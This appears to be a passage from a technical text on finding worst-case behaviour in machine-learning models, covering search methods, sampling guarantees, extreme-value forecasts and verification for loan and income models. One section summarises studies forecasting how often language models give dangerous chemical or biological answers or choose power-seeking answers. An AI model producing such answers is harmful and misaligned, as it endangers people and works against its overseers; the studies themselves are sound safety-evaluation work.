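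For data as small as the loan applications, a checker may not need a greedy search. At 18-degree spacing, there are 175 directions that change one or two features, so scoring all of them for 100 applicants takes 875,000 calls, fewer than the greedy search takes. Covering three features at similar spacing takes roughly 60 directions for each of the 35 combinations, or about 10 million calls, which is not much more than the bound for the greedy search. Scoring every direction also avoids the risk of getting stuck at a lower peak.

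The greedy method is useful when there are many features. With 100 features there are 161,700 combinations of three, and covering them all would take nearly 10 million directions for each data point. A greedy search over coordinate pairs would score at most about 29,000 directions. It leaves most combinations untested, so the faults it misses will tend to be those in which several features matter only together.

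Some theory supports greedy choices. In *Analyzing and Improving Greedy 2-Coordinate Updates for Equality-Constrained Optimization via Steepest Descent*, Ramesh, Mishkin and colleagues (2023) study a different problem in which an algorithm also changes two variables at a time, and they prove a convergence rate for choosing the pair greedily. Their result requires a smooth function, so it doesn't cover a utility computed from a random forest.

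### Using gradients, real or estimated

If the checker does have access to a neural network's gradients, one pass along the curve shows how the utility responds to every feature at once. For a property utility with squared loss and fixed end points,

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial v} = 2\int_a^b \big(f(x_0+tv) - h^*(t)\big)\; t\,\nabla f(x_0+tv)\,dt,$$

where $h^*$ is the acceptable curve closest to the current response. The program takes a step in this direction, keeps the $k$ largest entries of $v$, sets the others to zero and rescales the vector to length 1. Keeping only the largest entries is known as hard thresholding. With many features this is far cheaper than trying pairs, though it can still stop at a lower peak.

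Recent work on sparse black-box optimisation replaces the true gradient in such methods with an estimate. *Optimization over Sparse Support-Preserving Sets* (2025) estimates it by picking a small random set of features, drawing a random direction within that set and measuring how the function changes along it. The random draws make this estimate noisy. *New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* (2026) reduces the noise and analyses how this helps hard thresholding converge. Its experiments cover a regression problem and adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that fool a model. These methods suit a neural network accessed through a remote interface, because the network's outputs change smoothly. They don't overcome the flat stretches and jumps in a tree model's output.

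### Bayesian and evolutionary search

Bayesian optimisation aims to use very few evaluations. It fits a statistical model that is quick to compute, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far and uses it to predict which untested direction is most promising. This could be worthwhile here because every score takes 50 calls. *Kernel Learning for Sample Constrained Black-Box Optimization* (2025) says the method works well with fewer than 20 dimensions, which would include the loan data. Its results on larger problems are mixed. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, note that simple versions can do worse than random search above 10 dimensions.

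Several newer versions assume that the function depends on only a few inputs. One is SAASBO, a baseline in *BO4Mob* (2025), a set of test problems from urban traffic. The sparsity limit on directions is a different condition, because it restricts how many inputs the answer changes. If a loan model used all of its 100 features, SAASBO's assumption would be false, but a checker would still want a curve that changes only three.

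The assumption may not be necessary. Doumont's team mapped the inputs onto a sphere and fitted a simple linear model. With 1,000 evaluations, the model matched the best existing methods, including SAASBO, on problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions. No single method is best on every problem. The sampling method in *Adaptive Candidate Point Thompson Sampling for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2026) equals or beats its rivals on many benchmarks, but does worse than two of them on two other benchmarks.

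The closest recent parallel to searching over directions comes from chemistry. In *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate*, Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek (2026) searched a generative model's 256-dimensional latent space for good molecules, using 30 evaluations. They kept every candidate at the same distance from the origin, so in effect they searched over unit vectors. Their simplest method scores five starting molecules and 16 random candidates, then takes nine steps, rotating the best vector so far by an angle that shrinks from 34 to 9 degrees. After 30 evaluations, they detected no difference between this method and a Gaussian process restricted to the same sphere, although the Gaussian process was ahead earlier.

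A constant angle of 9 degrees did worse than the shrinking schedule, while constant angles of 20 and 34 degrees did about as well as the schedule. This suggests that greedy coordinate pairs could start with a coarse grid and leave fine angles for the end. The evidence is indirect, because the tested rotations change all 256 coordinates at once and so ignore sparsity.

Průšek and colleagues also tested CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidates and adjusts its sampling distribution to fit the ones that score well. CMA-ES beat their rotation method on most tasks in a separate benchmark with sparse structure. They advise searching the same set of candidates without a statistical model before crediting the model with a gain. The same advice applies to the test with 10,000 random directions. A fairer comparison for greedy coordinate pairs would also have drawn one-feature and two-feature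 directions, with all features on a common scale.

### Dividing queries among data points

All these optimisers improve the search over directions for one applicant. A joint search must also divide its queries among applicants. Giving each applicant the same number wastes most of the queries if the model has serious faults for only a few applicants.

This is a version of the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses which of several machines, or arms, to pull while learning what each pays. Here each data point is an arm, a pull scores one more direction from that point, and the reward is the utility. The checker wants the largest single reward, rather than the largest total as in the ordinary problem. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) credits Cicirello and Smith with introducing this variant in 2005 as the max K-armed bandit.

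Suppose every direction from applicant A has a utility between 0.002 and 0.004, while applicant B has a utility of 0.02 in one direction out of 50 and zero in the rest. A's average is 0.003 and B's is 0.0004, so an ordinary bandit algorithm would soon direct nearly all its queries to A. But 100 random directions from B have an 87 per cent chance of including one with a utility of 0.02, and no direction from A exceeds 0.004.

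*Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2026; first presented in 2014) measures performance by the gap between the largest value found and the largest value expected from always pulling the best arm. Its algorithm estimates how slowly the probability of very large values falls off for each arm, then favours the arm that could plausibly produce the largest value. The method requires heavy tails, meaning that values far above anything seen so far remain fairly likely. Utilities for a loan model don't have such tails, because they are squared differences between two probabilities and can't exceed 1.

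A closer match is the problem of choosing and tuning a machine-learning model automatically. Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, treat each type of model as an arm and one trial of its settings as a pull. Their algorithm, MaxUCB, pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\max(r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,n_i}) + \left(\frac{\alpha \log t}{n_i}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,n_i}$ are the scores from arm $i$ so far, $n_i$ is their number, $t$ is the total number of pulls and $\alpha$ controls how much the algorithm explores. The second term is a bonus for arms that it has rarely tried. The bonus keeps growing with $t$ for a neglected arm, so the algorithm eventually returns to every one.

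On 24 of 30 datasets in one benchmark and 64 of 103 in another, MaxUCB beat a single optimiser that searched all model types and settings together. The single optimiser is like a program that searches applicants and directions as one large space. MaxUCB also did considerably better than the older extreme-bandit methods tested.

A checker would have to adapt the rule, because the recommended setting, $\alpha = 0.5$, is for scores from 0 to 1. After 1,000 pulls, an applicant with ten of them would get a bonus of 0.12, about 75 times the highest utility that the greedy search found in the random forest. The scores would hardly affect the choice, so the program would divide its queries almost equally among the applicants. Rescaling the utilities would fix this.

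The shape of the score distribution is a more serious difference. In model tuning, most settings perform close to the best possible, so a few trials show roughly how good an arm can be. Directions probably have many utilities near zero and a few high ones. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that MaxUCB performs worse when the scores don't have the expected distribution. Their analysis also assumes that an arm's scores don't drift over time, whereas a greedy search improves its direction from round to round. On the benchmark where the best arm sometimes changed, a rival method designed for improving arms performed better on average.

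Applicants also differ from slot machines because they share a model, so a direction that reveals a fault for one may reveal it for others. A program could score each newly found direction on all 100 applicants with only 5,000 calls, then continue the search from the highest scorers. MaxUCB treats its arms as unrelated, and its developers suggest sharing information between arms as future work.

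## How close the maximum found is to the true worst case

The highest utility a joint search finds is a lower bound on the true worst case, which is the highest utility over all allowed directions and all inputs the model could receive. The winning curve consists of the model's actual outputs, so anyone can confirm its score by repeating the queries. But the true worst case may be much higher. Inouye and colleagues point out that a curve can draw attention to an interesting part of the model even if it isn't the global maximum.

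The lower bound applies to the utility as the program computed it. A coarse grid can inflate that utility, as in the earlier example with two features, so a checker should rescore the winning curve on a fine grid before quoting its utility. The curve must also contain only inputs that could occur, because the true worst case doesn't include impossible applicants.

### Missed directions and unsampled data points

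As before, $u(x)$ is the highest utility over all allowed directions from the data point $x$. Let $\hat u(x)$ be the utility that the search actually returns for $x$, which can't be higher than $u(x)$. If $W$ is the true worst case and $M$ the maximum found on the dataset $D$, then

$$W - M = \Big(W - \max_{x\in D} u(x)\Big) + \Big(\max_{x\in D} u(x) - \max_{x\in D}\hat u(x)\Big).$$

The first bracket is the loss from data points the search never tried, and the second is the loss from directions it missed. Neither can be negative.

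Both losses have already appeared in small examples. The greedy search stopped far short of the best direction in the model with three features. In the model with two features, changing a single feature produced a reversal at only one of the three data points, so a sample without that point would have given a maximum of zero.

A checker can estimate the loss from missed directions by running a much slower search on a few data points, such as one that scores every allowed direction on a fine grid of angles. If the slow search rarely beats the fast one, the fast one is probably good enough. The loss from unsampled data points is harder to measure because it depends on applicants the checker doesn't have, although random sampling does limit it.

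### What a random sample guarantees

Suppose the checker draws $n$ applicants independently from the population and runs the same search on each. Rank everyone in the population by the score $\hat u$ that this search would give them, and consider the top fraction $p$. One random applicant falls outside that group with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ fall outside it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose the checker draws $n$ applicants at random from the population. If at least one of them is among the highest-scoring fraction $p$, then at most a fraction $p$ of the population would score higher than the maximum found. The checker can hold this limit with confidence $1-(1-p)^n$. With 100 applicants and $p = 0.03$, the chance of missing the highest-scoring group is $0.97^{100} = 0.048$, so the checker can be 95 per cent confident that at most 3 per cent of the population would score higher.

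| Data points | Share that could score higher (95% confidence) | Chance of including a 1-in-10,000 case |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 299 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 95% |

A small sample will usually miss a rare fault, as the last column shows. If a model misbehaves for one applicant in 10,000, a search over 100 applicants will include such a case about 1 per cent of the time. The search must then also find the right direction. If it finds that direction for only half of the affected applicants, the checker needs about twice as many data points for the same chance of finding the fault.

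Statisticians call the maximum of such a sample an upper tolerance limit. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026), a paper on newer alternatives, traces the method to Wilks in 1941. The method works for any distribution of scores, and safety engineers use it when each simulation run takes a lot of computation. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the same sample sizes of 59 and 299. It also lists 459, which gives 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of cases lie above the maximum.

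The 3 per cent limit is cautious. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) gives the exact distribution for unbiased sampling, which implies that the share of the population below the maximum of $n$ draws has a $\text{Beta}(n, 1)$ distribution. With 100 applicants, the share above the maximum averages $1/101$, or about 1 per cent, and is below 0.7 per cent half the time.

Across many pairs of samples of equal size, the second sample has the higher maximum half of the time. In *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), a simulated sample of 59 had a maximum of about 45, and 234 of 1,000 further samples of 59 had a higher one. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the share of individual cases above 45. If that share was 0.45 per cent, for example, 59 new cases would have a 23 per cent chance of including at least one case above 45.

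When a recidivism model gives different scores for the two recorded races, the checker may want to know the largest gap in either direction. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* gives the share of cases covered by the interval from the lowest to the highest value in a sample. With 100 runs, the interval covers at least 95.3 per cent of cases with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 97 per cent when only the maximum matters.

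### When the guarantee fails

The calculation assumes that an applicant's score depends only on that applicant. The bandit methods for dividing queries among data points break this assumption, because how thoroughly they search one applicant depends on what they have found for the others. Reusing a direction found for one applicant on everyone else also breaks it. A checker can still use these methods on a first batch of applicants, then freeze the whole procedure, including any list of promising directions, and run it on a second batch. The guarantee then applies to the maximum of the second batch.

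The draws must also come from the right population. A bank usually has repayment records only for people it lent to, so rejected applicants are missing. If some kind of applicant is half as common in the records as among future customers, the checker needs about twice as many records to have the same chance of including one. If the records contain no applicants of that kind, a sample of any size will miss them.

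Control engineers get a similar guarantee from the scenario approach. They want the smallest limit $\theta$ that nearly all random cases stay within, but they solve for the smallest limit that holds for every case in a sample, which is the sample maximum. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) describes this as estimating a value at risk, the level that a quantity exceeds with no more than a chosen probability. According to the paper, the number of samples required doesn't depend on the system's complexity. A model with 7,000 features therefore needs no more applicants than one with seven, although finding the worst direction for each applicant becomes much harder.

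*SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that applies the approach to neural networks, uses the general formula

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{e}{e-1}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + n_\theta\Big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the share of cases allowed above the limit, $1-\beta$ is the confidence and $n_\theta$ is the number of quantities being chosen. With one quantity and 5 per cent for both $\Delta$ and $\beta$, it requires 127 samples. The direct calculation requires only 59, because the general formula also has to cover problems with many unknowns.

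All of these guarantees limit how many cases score higher than the maximum found, but not how much higher they score. For a bank with a million applicants, the 3 per cent not covered by the guarantee is 30,000 people, and the model could behave arbitrarily badly for any of them.

### Extrapolating beyond the sample

Extreme value theory offers an estimate of how bad the unseen cases are. It studies the largest values in random samples in the way that the central limit theorem studies averages. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three types of distribution after suitable rescaling, whatever distribution the individual values came from. One of these is the Gumbel distribution. If the maxima of some score $\psi$ follow it, then the probability $S(\psi)$ that a single case scores above $\psi$ satisfies

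$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

for high scores, with $a$ negative. A checker can fit this straight line to the highest scores in a small sample and extend it to rarer ones. The score that one case in $n$ exceeds is $Q(n) = -(\log n + b)/a$.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict how badly a language model would behave over many more queries than they had tested. Language models choose their answers partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. For each query they measure the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to the score

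$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises without limit as $p$ approaches 1. They then fit the line to the ten highest scores.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries shrinks $-\log p$ by a third. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. The forecast probability is therefore about 0.002 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 0.017 for the worst in 100,000. A developer could use 1,000 queries to predict that a deployment with 100,000 is likely to include one that produces the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

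Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel distribution, one of the three types the theory allows. They motivate this choice by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as developers use more computation. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. They acknowledge that a line fitted to ten scores is sensitive to chance, and that a small sample may not reach the part of the distribution where the scores follow a straight line.

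### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the sample. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the sampled scores.

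| | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts below the true value | 34% | 72% |

The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, yet 72 per cent were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. The method is therefore often useful but occasionally very inaccurate, and a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off. The lower rate of underestimates matters because an underestimate makes the model seem safer than it is.

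The method did better on larger probabilities. Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and measured how likely the model was, under each set, to choose a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and looked for a key word, the forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

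In all these tests, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller one, and both came from the same source. A company that deploys a model to billions of users would have to extrapolate much further, and its users may ask questions unlike those in the test.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of harmful answers using 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling needs for similar results. They sample from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They also used extreme value theory, and could predict both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. Their method requires changing the model's internal activations, so it doesn't work on a black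 box. They found that harmless-looking rewording could change a query's risk by several powers of ten, so a forecast from one set of wordings may not hold for another.

### Would it work for response curves?

A checker could apply the same extrapolation to the utilities from a joint search. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method outside language models, and fine-tunes models so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst scores. A loan model's utilities would need a different conversion. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the checker expects curves that never fall, the mean squared departure can't exceed 0.25, so $4U$ could replace the probability $p$.

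The assumption of a smooth tail is more doubtful. The utilities of a tree-based model may jump from one level to another. A rare bug is a worse problem. Suppose it affects one applicant in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 applicants has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of those affected. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from unaffected applicants, so the straight line extends ordinary behaviour and the forecast can miss the bug completely.

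A forecast estimates how often bad behaviour will occur among ordinary queries, while a direct search produces a specific example for someone to examine. Jones and colleagues point out that the optimiser running such a search can find cases so rare that they would never come up in use. It can also miss cases because it searched over the wrong kind of change or got stuck.

### Why queries alone give no upper bound

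A lower bound on the worst case can show that a model is unsafe, but a bank that wants to show its model is safe needs an upper bound. Querying a black-box model can't provide one without further assumptions about the model's output on inputs that haven't been tried.

One possible assumption, though false for tree-based models, is a limit on how quickly the output changes. Suppose a model has seven features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its output never changes by more than the largest change in any one feature. Dividing each feature's range into ten parts gives $10^7$ cells. Every input is within 0.05 of its cell's centre in each feature, so querying all $10^7$ centres determines the model's output everywhere to within 0.05. With 20 features, this would take $10^{20}$ queries.

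Wei and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the problem of finding where a model deviates most from a trusted reference. They use a result from research on bandits for a method that spends more queries on promising regions. After $q$ queries, the best value found falls short of the true maximum by at most the order of

$$\left(\frac{\ln q}{q}\right)^{1/(v+2)},$$

where $v$ measures how large the region of nearly maximal inputs is. If $v = 7$, halving the shortfall takes roughly 500 times as many queries. The formula gives only a rate of improvement. To turn it into an actual upper bound, the checker would need to know $v$ and a constant that depends on how smooth the difference between the models is, and a black box reveals neither.

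### Maximum deviation from a reference model

If the checker can read the model's internal structure, an upper bound is often possible. Wei and colleagues define the maximum deviation as

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the reference model and $D$ measures the gap between two outputs, for example the absolute difference in predicted probability. The certification set $\mathcal{C}$ contains every input that the model might conceivably receive, including unlikely ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. It can be the whole range of every feature, or all points within a distance $r$ of some real case.

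The maximum deviation is a stricter test than the contrast utility, which averages the squared gap along a curve. If two models never differ by more than 0.2 anywhere in the set, their mean squared difference along any curve inside it is at most $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The square of the maximum deviation is therefore an upper bound on the contrast utility for every direction and data point.

The difficulty of the calculation depends on the type of model. If $f$ and $f_0$ are both decision trees, each has a constant output within each of its boxes, called leaves, so a program only has to compare the outputs of each pair of overlapping leaves. Suppose the reference predicts a repayment probability of 0.3 for incomes below 2,000 and 0.7 otherwise, while the new tree predicts 0.4 for loans longer than 36 months and 0.8 otherwise. The four overlaps have gaps of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the maximum deviation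 is exactly 0.5, for loans of 36 months or less to people with incomes below 2,000.

An additive model adds up one term for each feature and converts the total into a prediction:

$$f(x) = g^{-1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^d f_j(x_j)\Big).$$

A program can find an additive model's highest output by maximising each term separately and adding the results. Suppose income contributes between −1 and 1 to the log-odds of repayment, duration between −0.5 and 0.3, and age between −0.2 and 0.2. The total ranges from −1.7 to 1.5, so the predicted probability ranges from 0.15 to 0.82. If the reference model is a tree, the program repeats this within each leaf. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of features, and the answer is exact as long as the features can vary independently within the set being searched.

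A random forest is harder because an input falls into one leaf of every tree, and there are an enormous number of possible combinations of leaves. Wei and colleagues adapt a search that builds these combinations one tree at a time. Each completed combination corresponds to real inputs, so its deviation is a lower bound on the maximum. For an unfinished combination, the algorithm assumes the worst compatible leaf in every remaining tree, even if those leaves don't overlap. This can only overstate the deviation, so it gives an upper bound. The algorithm drops any combination whose upper bound is below the largest deviation found so far. A checker can stop the search at any time and still have both bounds.

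The researchers stopped the search after two hours. On one dataset, the upper bound fell as they added trees to the forest, perhaps because averaging more trees makes the output smoother. But larger forests made it harder to complete any combination, so the lower bound became less useful.

### A dip in an income model

Wei and colleagues applied the method to the Adult Income data, which record people's work, education and finances and whether they earn more than \$50,000 a year. The reference model was an eight-leaf decision tree, and the new model was an explainable boosting machine, which is additive. They expanded the certification set outwards from the real cases in the test data and recorded where the two models differed most.

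The feature that contributed most was capital loss, the amount a person reports having lost on investments. While the set stayed close to the test cases, the largest deviation occurred at capital losses of zero or nearly zero. At a radius of 0.8 standard deviations and above, it occurred at losses between 1,598 and 1,759. The model's term for capital loss dips in that interval, which lowers the predicted chance of a high income. The dip is suspicious because people who report such losses usually have high incomes, and the rest of the term reflects that.

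Running the two models on the test cases alone would have identified someone with no capital loss, so the larger set was necessary. A person could also have found the dip by looking at the plot for capital loss, since an additive model has one complete plot for each feature. The search removed the need to examine every plot and decide which dips mattered.

### Two disagreements about mortgages

The same researchers examined US mortgage applications from 2018. They imagined a lender whose experts trust an eight-leaf tree and are considering replacing it with an additive model. The largest deviations in the two directions called for opposite responses.

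The applicants for whom the new additive model was most favourable relative to the tree had debt payments above 52 per cent of their income. The tree gave them a low probability of approval, while the additive model gave them a high one, largely because they had asked for preapproval, which strongly raised its prediction. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction and keep rejecting such risky applicants.

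Where the new additive model was least favourable, all the applicants fell into one leaf of the reference tree, which gave them all an approval probability of 0.652. The largest deviations were at the edge of that leaf, for people with incomes of \$28,500 or less who wanted to borrow at least the full value of a \$120,000 home. The additive model lowered its prediction as each of these figures got worse. An expert might well prefer the additive model here. The deviation was desirable because it revealed a weakness in the reference tree, which was too crude in treating all these applicants alike.

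No expert ruled on either case, so these are illustrations of how someone might use the results. They still show why Wei and colleagues advise against choosing a model by its maximum deviation. The feature values where the maximum occurs are at least as useful as the maximum itself.

Certification sets that allow every combination of feature values are the easiest to calculate with, but they include impossible people. In the income data, some of the worst cases were female husbands, although the features that made them impossible contributed little to the deviation. An upper bound over too large a set is still valid for the real inputs, but it may be much higher than necessary.

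### Searching a decision tree in place of the model

Checkers who can only query a model might hope to fit a readable model $\hat f$ to it and calculate an upper bound for that. Wei and colleagues explain why this doesn't work. If $D$ satisfies the triangle inequality, then

$$\max_{\mathcal{C}} D(f, f_0) \;\le\; \max_{\mathcal{C}} D(f, \hat f) + \max_{\mathcal{C}} D(\hat f, f_0).$$

The last term is easy to calculate. The middle term requires a limit on the error of $\hat f$ at every possible input, and they know of no explanation method that provides one. Accuracy on a million test cases isn't enough, since the largest error could be on an input that wasn't tested.

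A fitted model is still a good guide to where faults might be. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim use one to look for violations of monotonicity, in four steps:

1. Query the black box at many inputs, about 90 per cent of them random and the rest from the training data, and fit a decision tree to its answers.
2. Translate the tree into a logical formula and ask a solver for two inputs that violate monotonicity on the tree. A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist.
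3. Look for more such pairs, either by forbidding the feature values already used or by reversing one of the tree's conditions at a time, which leads the solver to other branches.
4. Check every pair on the black box. If none is a real violation, add the black box's answers to the data, fit the tree again and return to step 2.

One example is a decision tree that chooses a loan level from a person's income and employment contract length. At an income of 30, it offers a high loan for a contract length of 9 but only a medium loan for a length of 10. The five cases used to train the tree were monotone in contract length, so training on monotone data does not guarantee a monotone model.

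Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine types of model on ten datasets and allowed each testing method about 1,000 test pairs. Nobody knew in advance which of the 90 models were monotone, but every violation a method reported was real.

| Method | Models with a violation found (of 90) |
|---|---|
| Fitted tree and solver | 68 |
| Random pairs, chosen to be far apart | 58 |
| Random pairs from a standard testing tool | 42 |

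The training method LightGBM has an option that is supposed to guarantee monotone models, but the tree-based procedure found violations in two of the ten LightGBM models. Neither random method found any. Violations in those two models were so rare that random pairs were unlikely to include one.

In nine other models, random testing found violations that the tree-based procedure missed. All nine came from two datasets on which the models had low accuracy, and the tree fitted to the black box's answers probably generalised differently from the black box. In seven of the 90 cases, the solver proved that the first tree was monotone and the procedure stopped, but that proof did not cover the black box. The procedure therefore gives better lower bounds than random testing but no upper bound. A checker could also run a random search to limit the risk from a poorly fitted tree.

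### Proving monotonicity for neural networks

If the checker has a neural network's weights, a solver can work on the network itself. Most proofs made this way concern networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. For any given combination of units at zero, the network is a linear formula, and linear problems are easy to solve. The difficulty is that a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations.

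A program can check monotonicity in income by giving two copies of the network the same applicant, but with a higher income in the second copy. A solver then searches for a counterexample, which is a case where the second score is lower than the first. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is monotone in income for every applicant in the permitted range, and the worst-case utility for income is zero.

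A partial result is useful too. Suppose the solver proves that no increase in income lowers the score by more than $\delta$. Subtracting $\delta/2$ from the highest score reached so far along the response curve gives a curve that never falls and is within $\delta/2$ of the model's output everywhere, so the mean squared departure can't exceed $\delta^2/4$. For example, a proof that the score never drops by more than 0.1 limits the utility to 0.0025 for all applicants.

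*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking whether a ReLU network is monotonic is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but a method that always settles the question in a reasonable time exists only if P equals NP, which remains an open problem. Checking whether a network's output stays within given limits is equally hard. Existing programs for that task can therefore decide monotonicity without modification, and researchers compare the leading ones in an annual competition.

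This applies to the hardest networks, and a particular loan model may be easy to verify. But the hard cases aren't limited to contrived weights. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, under standard assumptions, adding small random noise to every weight doesn't make exact verification easy on average. The proofs also usually treat numbers as exact, while a real network rounds them at every step, and including the rounding can make the problem harder still.

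Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers had mostly tested verification programs on small neighbourhoods around an input, typically within 0.1 on a scale where each feature runs from 0 to 1. A bank needs a result that covers the whole range of every feature, which is a much larger region.

Different programs also do well at finding a fault and at proving that there is none. In the experiments of *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a tool called Oliva found more counterexamples than the other tools because it is designed to refute quickly rather than prove exhaustively. The paper's own method was faster overall than a leading verifier, αβ-CROWN. A checker might reasonably run a fast search for faults first and start a slow proof only if the search finds none.

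### Combining lower and upper bounds

The methods differ mainly in what they need to know about the model and its inputs.

| Method | What the checker gets | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Joint search | A lower bound and a curve to examine | Queries |
| Random sample of data points | A limit on how many cases score higher | Queries, independent draws and a fixed search |
| Extreme value forecast | An estimate for a larger set of cases | Queries and a smooth tail that the sample already reaches |
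| Fitted tree and solver | Confirmed violations | Queries and a tree that resembles the model |
| Maximum deviation | An exact value or an upper bound | The structure of both models and a suitable set of inputs |
| Neural network verification | A proof or a counterexample | The weights and enough computing time |

A lower and an upper bound are most informative together. Suppose a joint search over income finds a utility of 0.0016, and a solver proves that the score never drops by more than 0.1 as income rises. The true worst case is then between 0.0016 and 0.0025, so further searching can add little. If the solver can only rule out drops of more than 0.4, the upper bound is 0.04, which is 25 times the maximum found. The search may have missed a serious fault, the solver may have run out of time, or the worst inputs may describe applicants who could not exist. The checker can narrow this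 down by using the solver to look for a specific applicant whose score drops by, say, 0.3. If it finds one who could exist, the checker can run the search again from that applicant's data.

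## Running the search on new data without labels

Lenders often want to use a model on people whose outcomes are still unknown. A bank that moves into a new region receives applications on the first day but has to wait two years to learn whether customers repay a 24-month loan. Until then, it can't measure the model's accuracy on them. It can still run a joint search because the search doesn't compare the model's outputs with correct answers.

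Inouye and colleagues allow the search data to be new inputs without class labels, because a property utility needs only the model's outputs and a class of acceptable curves, and a contrast utility needs only the outputs of two models. The search can include applicants the bank rejects, who will never have a repayment record.

The search checks the model against a stated expectation instead of labels, such as the rule that a higher income never lowers the score. Unlike a label, which describes one person, this rule applies to every applicant. The rule must be right, though, and it only concerns how the score changes.

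### Steps for a new population

A bank could run the search on new customers as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of new applications before anyone accepts or rejects them, and an equally large sample of old ones.
2. Choose the utility measure and the allowed directions, and write down which features should raise the score. Doing this first stops anyone from adjusting the expectation to suit the model.
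3. Set the range of each feature from both samples together.
4. Run the same search on every application and store its highest utility.
5. Rescore the top curves on a finer grid and set aside those that depend on impossible inputs.
6. Give the remaining curves to someone who knows lending, who separates faults from reasonable behaviour and lists the cases that only repayment records could settle.

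Steps 1 and 3 may look like minor details, but the main published example shows why they matter.

### A network trained on larger loans

Inouye and colleagues imagined a bank that had lent only to high-income customers and wanted to start lending to low-income ones. They trained a deep neural network on the 884 German loans above 1,000 Deutschmarks and held out the 116 loans of 1,000 or less. The network correctly classified 80 per cent of the larger loans and 76 per cent of the smaller ones. The researchers then searched each group for the least monotone response curve. They wrote that the difference between the two worst cases "appears to be minimal", which would give the bank confidence in using the network for the new customers.

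The researchers write about income, but they split the data by loan amount, and the data contain no income feature. A wealthy person may borrow 800 marks and a poor person 5,000, so the result concerns small loans and provides little evidence about low-income customers.

This example uses labels only to calculate the two accuracies, which are weak evidence. With 116 loans, an accuracy of 76 per cent has a standard error of about four percentage points, as large as the gap between the groups. The network was also trained on all 884 larger loans, so the 80 per cent probably overstates its accuracy on new loans unless it comes from cross-validation. The case for extending the network to small loans therefore depends heavily on the search.

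### Comparing groups of different sizes

The larger group has more chances to produce an extreme curve. If the network treated both kinds of loan alike, each of the 1,000 loans would be equally likely to have the highest utility, and that loan would be in the larger group with probability

$$\frac{884}{884+116} = 0.884.$$

The larger loans would therefore appear to have the worse fault 88 per cent of the time, even if the groups did not differ. If very high utilities were three times as common among small loans, the highest utility overall would still come from a larger loan 72 per cent of the time. Very high utilities would have to be 7.6 times as common among small loans for the highest to be equally likely to come from either group.

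Two nearly equal maxima could be a mild warning that the network behaves worse on the smaller group, because 116 loans would usually have a lower maximum than 884 if it behaved equally well on both. But the maxima may also be close because many loans lead to the same fault, in which case a larger sample barely raises the maximum.

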